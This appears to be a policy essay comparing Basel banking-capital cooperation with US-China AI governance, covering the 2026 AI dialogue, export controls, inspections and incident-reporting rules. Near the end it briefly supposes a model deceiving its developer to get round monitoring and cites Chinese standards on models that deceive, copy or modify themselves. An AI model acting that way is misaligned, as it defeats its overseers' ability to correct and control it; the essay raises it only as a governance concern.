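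Even the easy agreement could fail if the rivalry were more bitter. If B subtracted all of A's payoff from its own, its score under standard X would be −1, and it would do better to leave. Countries' interests in bank capital are less opposed than the coordination table implies, because a bank failure in one country can cause losses in another. By Simmons's figures, claims on other banks averaged about 58% of total assets between 1983 and 1997 in the countries that reported to the BIS.

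Snidal also argued that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors. The Basel Committee has members from 28 jurisdictions. If China rejected a useful rule because it helped American banks slightly more, China could lose ground to Europe, Japan and India.

Robert Powell argued that a state has reason to fear a rival's larger gain when the rival could turn it into a military advantage and war would do little enough damage to be a real option. Otherwise, a state can accept an unequal deal that leaves it better off. Baldwin reprinted Powell's paper alongside those of Grieco and Snidal in *Neoliberalism, neorealism, and world politics*.

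Bank capital rules pose little of that danger. Sound banks may eventually help a country pay for a war, but the connection is indirect, and a small difference in capital requirements would hardly change the military balance. Someone who accepts Grieco's argument could still expect China and the United States to cooperate on these rules, so their cooperation does little to settle whether he was right about matters closer to military power.

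### How far does the case shift the odds?

An observation favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first. Successful cooperation on banking is likely whether rivals share technical rules only where security is not at stake or even where it is. It is unlikely only if rivals almost never share technical rules.

The probabilities below are invented to show how the reasoning works. "Before" is how likely a reader thought each view was before learning about Basel.

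| View | Before | Chance of cooperation on banking if the view is true | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals almost never share technical rules | 30% | 5% | 3% |
| They share them only where security is not at stake | 50% | 80% | 67% |
| They share them even where security is at stake | 20% | 90% | 30% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two percentages in its row, divided by the sum of the three products, 59.5%. For the bottom row, 20% of 90% is 18%, and 18 ÷ 59.5 is about 30%.

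The long record of Chinese compliance raises the probability of the most optimistic view from 20% to 30%, almost entirely because it makes the most pessimistic view much less likely. A reader who had already rejected the pessimistic view, and who kept the other two in the same proportion, would start with 29% for the optimistic view and end with 31%.

The result depends heavily on the 80% figure, which seems reasonable because Basel III was cheap for Chinese banks, useful to Chinese officials and had little to do with military power. Someone who thinks rivalry usually spoils even harmless cooperation might choose 50% instead. The same reader would then go from 29% to 42%, a real change that still leaves the narrower view more likely.

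China's further "compliant" grades add less evidence than they seem to. Five grades would be much stronger evidence than one if each tested China under different conditions. But most of China's grades came from the same kind of review, which covered written rules in a field where security was hardly an issue, so whatever explains the first grade probably explains much of the rest.

Basel is also a selected case, since people cite it as a precedent partly because it worked. Few people would cite the talks on subsidised export loans as a model, because they lasted eight years and produced no agreement. Those talks had little to do with military security, so rivals may refuse a common rule that would cost their companies business even where security is not at stake.

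### What would be better evidence?

A stronger test would be a case where the two remaining views predict different results. The rule would limit something that both governments considered important to their military power, and both would have accepted it when relations were already bad. Each side could gain by breaking it in secret, and keeping it would require a real sacrifice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of cooperation in such a case were 60% if rivals share rules even where security is at stake, and 10% if they do not. Cooperation would then raise the probability of the optimistic view from 31% to about 73%, and failure would lower it to about 17%, both much larger changes than Basel produced.

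China's concession on audit inspections meets some of these conditions, because China had raised a security objection and relations were poor. But China conceded under threat of delisting, so the case is better evidence of what pressure can achieve than of what rivals will accept willingly.

Money laundering may be a better comparison within finance. Drezner noted in 2012 that the Financial Action Task Force had recently admitted China. A good Chinese record there would be stronger evidence than another top grade in Basel, because countries can profit from lax enforcement against money laundering and the task force's reviews cover more than the written law. The comparison would still involve security only indirectly.

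The Basel Committee's next reviews, from 2027, will test whether peer review works while relations are hostile. A deep slump in China would be a harder test. In the slowdown of 2012, China only dropped plans that went beyond the common minimum. If China kept to the minimum in practice even when doing so stopped banks from lending as much as its leaders wanted, that would be much better evidence that it can accept a rule against its immediate interests.

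None of these tests would put military power directly at stake, as arms-control inspections did when rivals let each other check the weapons themselves.

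## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and who proposes Basel-style rules for it?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. By the American account, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. They have not announced any common rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) or any way to check what the other does. Several people have proposed international bodies modelled partly on financial regulation, but governments have not set up any of them.

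### Proposals that borrow from financial regulation

In April 2024 Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee and since July 2025 the head of the BIS, gave a speech in Washington called *Managing AI in banking: are we ready to cooperate?* The speech was about banks' own use of AI and how their supervisors should respond to it together. China already had a seat on the Committee, so he didn't need to ask when to admit it. The supervisors could also build on existing powers, since they have been approving and rejecting banks' statistical models since the 1990s. But they have no authority over companies that develop frontier models, and the proposals for regulating those companies come mostly from researchers.

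Some of these proposals are modeled on the Financial Stability Board. In 2019, Robert Fay, a former Bank of Canada official at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, suggested a Digital Stability Board, mainly to coordinate rules on online platforms and data. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board to watch for disruptions from AI that could spread across borders and to help governments respond. Bremmer and Suleyman feared that a single country staying out could undo the rules, so their scheme needs China from an early stage. They proposed a separate arrangement, borrowing from arms control, to address the danger of a Chinese-American arms race.

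A board of this kind would have little to coordinate at first. The Financial Stability Board writes few detailed rules itself and relies on bodies such as the Basel Committee, whose members regulate banks in their own countries. AI has technical standards organisations, but no committee of regulators with power over the leading developers.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and colleagues, starts from the tasks that might need an international body and describes four possible institutions. They would build expert agreement on risks, set standards, spread access to the technology and do safety research, respectively. The standard-setting body is the closest to the Basel Committee. It would set international standards for advanced models, help countries implement them and possibly monitor compliance later. Duncan Snidal, who criticized Grieco in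 the debate over relative gains, was a co-author. The paper is more about what such bodies should do than about who should join and when, so it does not settle whether or when China should be a member.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) sets out one scheme in much more detail. An International AI Organization would examine how well each country oversees its AI developers and certify the countries, not the companies, that meet the standard. Basel reviewers also grade a country's rules rather than its banks, but the penalty for failing here would be far harsher than a poor Basel grade. Certified countries would refuse goods made with the help of AI in uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. A carmaker that used AI to design its cars in an uncertified country could not export them to certified ones.

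Trager and his co-authors took the idea more from the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, than from Basel. The scheme resembles the American threat to delist Chinese companies, since both attach a heavy commercial penalty to refusing oversight. China could presumably join once its oversight met the standard, and the prospect of losing exports would give it a strong reason to. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China for other reasons, and certification would be worth less to China if those restrictions stayed in place afterwards. The scheme covers only civilian AI.

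Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* makes a more modest proposal, which would include China from the start but begin without rules. Technical specialists from the main agencies in both governments would meet often to share research and plans for assessing and reducing the risks of AI models, without trading concessions. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust. The Basel Committee began in a fairly similar way. Its members met for more than 13 years before they agreed on a minimum capital ratio, although they had no rival on the scale of China among them.

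### Talks since 2024

| Date | Occasion | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First talks between the governments, in Geneva | No joint statement, joint project or rules |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden meets Xi Jinping in Lima | Both affirm human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Donald Trump visits Beijing | Agreement to hold talks between the governments |
| September 2026 | AI session during trade talks in the United States | No separate result announced |
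| September 2026 | Xi visits Washington | AI Dialogue established, incident channel agreed |
| November 2026 | Trump meets Xi in Shenzhen | Understanding on military AI, by the American account |

In Geneva the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to export controls on AI chips. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as preparation for later talks, and calls it progress that the two sides could discuss AI calmly at all. After Trump returned to office in 2025, his government was lukewarm about reviving the talks, and the two countries mostly argued about chips.

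In May 2026, the leaders agreed to try again. China's foreign ministry confirmed this within days, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), while the White House made no formal announcement at first. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was hard to add them "when we are competing with each other". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which would include criminals and terrorists. Both governments have reason to want that.

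Each side also told its own public that it was negotiating from strength. Bessent said the Chinese were "substantially behind us". According to a July summary in Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Asia Times expected the agenda to include intellectual property protection as well as the risks of frontier models. American officials probably had distillation in mind, which a Reuters report on the proposed agenda, carried by ThePrint, explained as training a cheaper model on the output of a more expensive one.

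The AI session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's account, which listed tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council among the subjects discussed. The ministry said nothing about the AI dialogue except that it had happened.

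### What the September agreement contains

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's state visit, including three sentences on AI. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", planned the next exchange for November, and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

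The American text is almost the same as the Chinese one, apart from its vocabulary. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so the American text is no narrower than the Chinese one. The governments had promised only to talk, so they had less to disagree about than in the audit agreement of 2022.

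Bessent gave a fuller description on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share testing methods through the dialogue and use the channel for direct alerts about serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com carried longer extracts, in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

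Neither government has said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They would also have to decide which incidents count as serious. If thieves copied a Chinese company's model, for example, the two governments might disagree about whether China should report the theft at once, report it only after an attack, or treat it as a domestic crime. Without such definitions, the channel could still help in an emergency because officials would know whom to call, but neither government could show that the other had broken its promise by staying silent.

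### The understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He also said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

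Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. If humans must take part in every military decision, a drone may not pick its own target. If the rule covers only major operations, an officer could approve an attack and let each drone choose the targets. No published text shows which rule the leaders accepted.

The Chinese account is vaguer still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's own view and did not mention military decisions. The only agreement it reported was to draw up an action plan for relations in general. This makes Bessent's account hard to confirm but does not contradict it, since official summaries often leave things out. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep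 humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

The governments had promised to hold another exchange in their AI dialogue in November. Before the summit, Bessent said the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's report of his remarks afterwards mentions a dialogue session. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

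### Which officials take part, and what can they order?

Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, with support from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Geopolitechs concluded that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans saw them as being about security and risk.

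Economic officials took over the AI talks in 2026. The Standard's *US China to hold AI talks in September sources say* reported in July that Bessent would lead the American side. ThePrint named two possible leads for the Chinese side: Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart, and Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. Since the session was part of the trade talks, He Lifeng probably led the Chinese side. The science minister, Yin Hejun, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, were also possible participants.

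These people are more senior than the officials who usually attend the Basel Committee, and they have direct access to their presidents. But a Basel delegate typically comes from an agency that can order a bank to raise capital, whereas the US Treasury neither licenses AI models nor decides whether a company may release one. In May Bessent said that everything the leading American developers had done with the government on safety was "voluntary". The Commerce Department holds the strongest American power over AI abroad, the control of chip exports. Its secretary had disagreed with the Treasury over how to use that power, though Bessent played down their differences in November.

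China has somewhat more legal power at home. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration runs this system and can keep a model off the Chinese market. But the rules mostly cover the content a model may produce, and a regulator skilled at checking for forbidden content may know little about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

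The AI talks benefit from being part of trade negotiations, because both presidents care about the schedule, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them. The trade war did not interrupt the Basel Committee's reviews.

### Chinese bodies and the network of safety institutes

Beijing also wants a wider forum. On 28 September 2026, three days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. At the time of the Geneva talks, the American government did not endorse a UN-centred system and, according to Geopolitechs, preferred to speak of "global consensus" rather than rules or standards.

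At an annual conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in the city. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. The partnerships are a sign of diplomatic support, but they don't make those countries members of the organisation.

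In February 2025, several Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes formed a coalition called the China AI Safety and Development Association. It represents Chinese expertise abroad and gives China a point of contact with foreign safety researchers, but it has no power to regulate companies. Its nearest foreign counterparts are the national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

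Ten of these governments formed an international network in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They work on common methods for testing models, which makes the network the closest AI equivalent of the specialists who do the Basel Committee's technical work. China was not a founding member. The leading banking supervisors also met without China before 2009, but in AI China is now building an organisation of its own.

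### How this compares with banking in 2009

| | Bank supervision in early 2009 | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing body | Basel Committee, 34 years old, with a permanent secretariat | Chinese-American dialogue, established in September 2026 |
| Common measure | Capital ratio, in use since 1988 | None agreed |
| Legal power at home | Supervisors can order banks to raise capital | China screens services offered to the public, while American developers' safety work with the federal government was voluntary as of May 2026 |
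| China's position | Invited into a body that others had built | One of two founders |

The lack of a common measure may take longest to fix. The Basel supervisors disagreed about definitions and weights, but by 2009 they had spent two decades refining a single ratio. For AI, the easiest number to compare is the amount of computation used to train a model. A 2023 US executive order, which Trump later revoked, used it to decide which models developers had to report. But computation, like a bank's total assets, measures size, and a small model trained for hacking could be more dangerous than a large one trained to translate.

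Testers can measure danger more directly by giving a model a harmful task, but the result depends on how they run the test. Suppose American and Chinese testers ask the same model to break into a protected computer, and each attempt has a 3% chance of success. The model's chance of breaking in is 3% if the Americans allow one attempt, but about 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) if the Chinese allow 100 independent attempts and need only one to work. Under a common rule that banned any model with more than a 10% chance, the United States would allow this model and China would ban it. Different definitions of capital cause the same problem in banking.

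The exchange on testing methods that Bessent described could therefore be the most useful part of the dialogue, even if it produces no rule at first. If specialists from both countries separately tested the same publicly available model and compared their results, they would learn how far their methods differ without either country having to reveal an unreleased model.

China's early presence is an advantage that banking lacked. Nobody could later tell Chinese officials to accept AI rules that others had written, as happened with Basel I. Being there early also gives China more bargaining power than it had over Basel III. Trump said of the AI race in May that "mostly it is the two of us". Common rules that left out either country would miss many of the most capable models.

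The political mandate is weaker than the one G20 leaders gave financial regulators after Lehman Brothers collapsed. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

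## Does AI's importance to national security make the case different?

AI's importance to national security makes it a harder case than bank capital, especially where one country would have to look at another's models, chips or test results. Security matters much less for written rules, which foreign officials can compare without seeing a model. Bank regulation also had advantages unrelated to security, such as an agreed capital ratio, that AI lacks.

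### Who gains from a common rule?

American banks don't become weaker when China makes its own banks safer. With AI, a government has more reason to worry about who gains, because a model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can also help an army find flaws in an enemy's. If a common rule slowed developers in both countries, the leading country might lose a military advantage it valued more than the added safety.

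Both governments describe AI as a matter of national security. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), aims to prevent companies from countries of concern training advanced models on American chips. A month earlier, China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), one of the commerce ministry's aims was to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* described the change as routine and not directed at any country, but the list includes the kinds of models and computing clusters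 that China and the United States are competing over.

Common rules can also favour one country's companies. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the spread of Chinese standards would hurt American developers. One such standard makes developers sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. In practice, this excludes material that the Communist Party finds politically inconvenient. If other countries copied the standard, Chinese models would already comply, while an American company would have to build a separate version, censor its answers or leave the market. This is a good reason to care who writes the common rules, but it does not set AI apart from banking, since Basel I was also meant to stop some countries' rules from favouring their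 own banks.

The fear of helping a rival competes with the fear of an accident that would hurt both countries, such as losing control of a very capable model. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements on such dangers from officials and experts in both countries. Because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their collection shows that the worry exists on both sides but not how common it is. Official Chinese documents are better evidence. A 2024 security standard quoted in the paper called for companies to be cautious with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* reports that the 2025 revision of China's AI Safety Governance Framework also covers loss of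 control.

Rivalry still affects a country's choices when both sides share a danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country gains 10 points by skipping a safety test and its rival loses 10, but each country loses 1,000 if there is an accident. A country that cares only about its own score will skip the test if the chance of an accident is below 1%, because the expected loss from an accident is then less than the 10 points it gains. If it also wants its rival to do badly, and so subtracts half of the rival's score from its own, it will skip the test if the chance is below 3%. (At 3%, its own expected score is −20 and its rival's is −40, so subtracting half of −40 gives zero.) The rivalry makes it accept three times the risk, but it would still want the test if the chance were above 3%.

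Finance is also more closely tied to national security than the argument assumes. On 31 July 2012, weeks after the CBRC issued its Capital Rules, the US Treasury cut China's Bank of Kunlun off from the American financial system for dealing with sanctioned Iranian banks. The Basel Committee's review of China's rules began the following January, with a Federal Reserve expert on the team. The two governments could keep their dispute over payments to Iran separate from their work on bank capital because nobody can use a risk weight to enforce sanctions. Commercial and security issues are harder to separate for a frontier model, since the same model can be both a commercial product and a weapon. But a common deadline for reporting AI accidents gives neither side much to use against the other.

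### When the rule itself is secret

The 2013 reviewers worked mainly from public rules, but part of the equivalent American rule on AI is classified. According to Asia Society, an executive order of June 2026 directs national security agencies to draw up a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, in coordination with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing centre. The benchmark determines which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order encourages developers of these models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but they may decline.

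Publishing the threshold could reveal what American agencies can do in cyber operations, so the government has a reason to keep it secret. But a foreign reviewer who cannot see it cannot tell which models the policy covers. A Basel team would have the same difficulty if a country published its minimum capital ratio but kept its risk weights secret.

Test results can be even more sensitive. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Cryptography, which protects bank payments as well as military messages, has now raised a similar problem. According to Digg's summary of a New York Times report from early December 2026, the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research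 and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. A full report on a model that can find such weaknesses would list the codes it can weaken, and no government would willingly show that list to a rival's inspectors.

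China is also becoming more protective. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The October draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

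Requests for access also arouse suspicion. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. Asia Society warns that officials in Washington can easily take this as a demand for American technology. Both views are reasonable, since the access that lets an expert test a model thoroughly may also help a competitor copy it.

Supporters of a Basel-style review can answer that it would not need any of this. The 2013 team never examined a bank's loan files, and an AI team could compare laws without examining a model. This answer works for most AI laws, but not for a rule with a secret threshold. It is also a large concession, because reviewing written rules reveals little about how dangerous a country's models are.

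### How New START let rivals count warheads

Rivals have accepted much more intrusive inspections over nuclear weapons. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year on the other's territory, ten at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers and eight at sites that held only non-deployed equipment.

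The inspectors named the site they would visit only after they had arrived in the country. At a missile base they picked one missile, and the hosts covered its warheads and then opened its front end. The inspectors counted the covered objects and checked the total against the number the hosts had declared, without learning how the warheads worked.

Even a small quota of inspections can discourage cheating. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on 40 of its 400 missiles, and inspectors made ten visits a year, checking one randomly chosen missile each time. They would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching at least one violation in a year, and about 88% over two years.

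Several things made these inspections acceptable. Both countries had the same quota and arsenals of similar size. The covers protected warhead designs, and the limit on visits reduced disruption and opportunities for spying. Satellites could already see silos and submarines, so the inspections revealed less that was new. American and Soviet officials had also been inspecting each other's missile sites since 1988, under an earlier treaty.

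Something like the covers might work for AI. An inspector could choose a test, let the developer's own staff run it, and find out only whether the model passed. Inspectors could also count the chips in a data centre, because chips are physical objects. Models are harder to monitor than missiles, which stay in their silos until somebody moves them. After the inspectors leave, a developer can copy a model to another site or make it more capable with further training, and satellites would not detect either change. Frontier models also belong to companies with trade secrets and customers, whereas the missiles belonged to the two governments. Asia Society thinks an arms-control approach may not work for talks on testing and releasing models, because so much commercial interest is involved.

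New START is good evidence that bitter rivals can inspect each other, but weaker evidence that China and the United States would do so for AI. Its inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, as did Russia's peer reviews in Basel. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China has never accepted such inspections of its nuclear forces, and it has refused to join American and Russian limits while its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It does admit international inspectors to its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not object to all weapons-related inspections.

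### What can each side still withhold?

A foreign supervisor could refuse a Chinese bank a licence, which gave China one reason to look well regulated. In AI, the two countries have already closed much of their markets to each other, so each has less market access left to withdraw.

The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes a brief opening. In January 2026 Washington began to consider individual applications to export the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor, and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, and it withheld approval for large imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several major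 Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why.

The November rule closed another route by requiring a licence for overseas data centres that use advanced American chips to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences to export such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid the export requirement if they meet reporting conditions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

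Software and company takeovers face barriers too. The US government ordered 102 civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to remove any they had, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the order to late July, although the government published it only on 19 October. The order may have changed little, since there was no public sign that any agency was using DeepSeek in its working systems. China stopped Meta from buying Manus, which had developed an AI agent in China before moving to Singapore. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, puts the price at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion and calls the case an important influence on China's new export controls.

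The H200 episode makes U.S. leverage look especially weak. Washington offered chips that Chinese companies wanted, and Beijing kept the companies from getting most of them. If China is willing to go without the chips, neither promising more nor threatening to withhold them will secure much cooperation.

However, licences mattered less in banking than the argument assumes. The Federal Reserve approved ICBC's American purchase before China adopted its Capital Rules, and China's strongest reasons for adopting them were domestic. An AI rule could also succeed if both governments had domestic reasons to want it. Beijing has its own reasons to want prompt warnings of AI-driven attacks on its infrastructure, whatever Washington offers, but it has no obvious domestic reason to accept a limit on how capable its models become.

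American and Chinese companies also compete for customers in other countries. Chinese models have become more popular abroad because they are cheap and improving, and China's draft controls exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. If India or Brazil required every developer to report serious incidents, both American and Chinese companies would have a reason to comply. But a government that imposed such a rule would need enough customers to make leaving expensive, and it would risk a dispute with whichever power disliked the rule.

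The two governments have kept talking about safety despite their trade disputes. On 20 October, China's commerce ministry condemned the American order but, in the same statement, called on the United States to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

### Is there a capital ratio for AI?

Bank supervisors had a shared number to argue about, while AI has no agreed measure of risk. But China and the United States have started using some of the same figures to decide which models matter. China's draft would restrict exports of a large model's core technology if training it took at least 10²⁶ calculations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same figure to decide which developers it covers.

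According to Rong, the Chinese draft would also cover a model that has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) or ranks among the world's ten most capable. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. It would still be exempt because DeepSeek has published it for anyone to download. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is not public, so it would not be exempt.

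The shared threshold is a poor measure of danger and will soon be out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that AI algorithms become around 400% more efficient each year. If that means a developer gets five times as much from the same computing power, a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations one year could be matched with 2 × 10²⁵ the next and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after, far below the threshold. Ball also points out that many earlier thresholds missed models that had gained much of their reasoning ability from extra training at a later stage.

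The capital ratio had similar problems and was still useful. Basel I gave most company loans the same weight regardless of the company's credit risk, and supervisors have spent more than three decades correcting the weights. The Basel Committee's first agreement, the 1975 Concordat on foreign branches, required no measurement. Governments could likewise start AI rules with duties that are easy to check, such as a deadline for reporting a theft. The lack of a risk measure would matter more if they wanted to ban models above a certain level of danger, because they would then need to agree on that level.

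### Can slow rules keep up?

The Basel Committee published its final Basel III reforms in 2017 and expects to publish its review of how China adopted them in late 2029, 12 years later. Ball wrote in 2025 that developers were changing their AI models almost every week. Export policy has also changed quickly. Washington eased its licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping it to China. An international agreement that depended on those licences would have needed rewriting within a year.

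Much of Basel's delay came after the members had agreed, when banks lobbied against the reforms and some governments waited for others. Writing the rules can be much quicker. The Committee issued its first revisions to Basel II ten months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. China and the United States took four months to go from promising AI talks to an incident channel, although a channel requires much less of them than a capital rule does.

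A duty to report stolen models can stay useful through many generations of models, while a limit on a particular ability may be out of date before it takes effect. Ball recommends regulating the companies rather than each model. Under his plan, private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that met a high standard of care, and those developers would get some protection from lawsuits when customers misused their models. Competing private bodies might update their standards faster than a ministry. For an international agreement, though, China and the United States would each have to trust the bodies the other had authorised.

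Bank supervisors had regulators at home to carry out what they agreed in Basel. Both governments are also weaker on AI because of what Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap", in which power lies mostly with officials who know little about testing models rather than with those who know how to do it. CAISI has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but it cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days. The China AI Safety and Development Association does not test models itself, though some of its member institutions do.

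### Reviewing the rules on serious AI incidents

Incident reporting is a useful test of how much a Basel-style review could achieve. US and Chinese economic officials had already discussed early warnings of AI threats at talks in New York before the September 2026 summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Suppose the two governments agreed on a minimum standard that required developers to notify the authorities within 72 hours of any serious incident, including the theft of a frontier model or a model evading its developer's control. Officials from each country would then review the other's rules.

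Reviewers would first have to decide which documents counted. The main American rules are state laws. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In China, the internet regulator's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give ordinary network operators four hours to report a serious incident. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is non-binding guidance, so reviewers who followed the Basel approach would leave it out.

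The reviewers could then compare the California and Chinese texts against two invented incidents.

| Incident | California's SB 53 | China's cybersecurity incident rules |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a frontier model, and nobody is hurt | No report required, because the law covers such thefts only if they cause death or injury | Report within four hours if the damage is serious enough |
| A model deceives its developer to get round monitoring during normal use, which shows a much higher risk of catastrophe | Report within 15 days | Probably no report unless the model also damages a network or data |

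Neither text would fully meet the imagined standard. California's deadline is too long for most incidents, and its definition leaves out many thefts. China's deadline is much shorter than the standard requires, but its rules cover damage to networks and data, not the behaviour of a model. The Chinese side could point to other binding rules that fill the gap, as the CBRC did with its notices in 2013, or issue new ones during the review. The American side would have more trouble, because the federal government cannot simply order California to amend its law.

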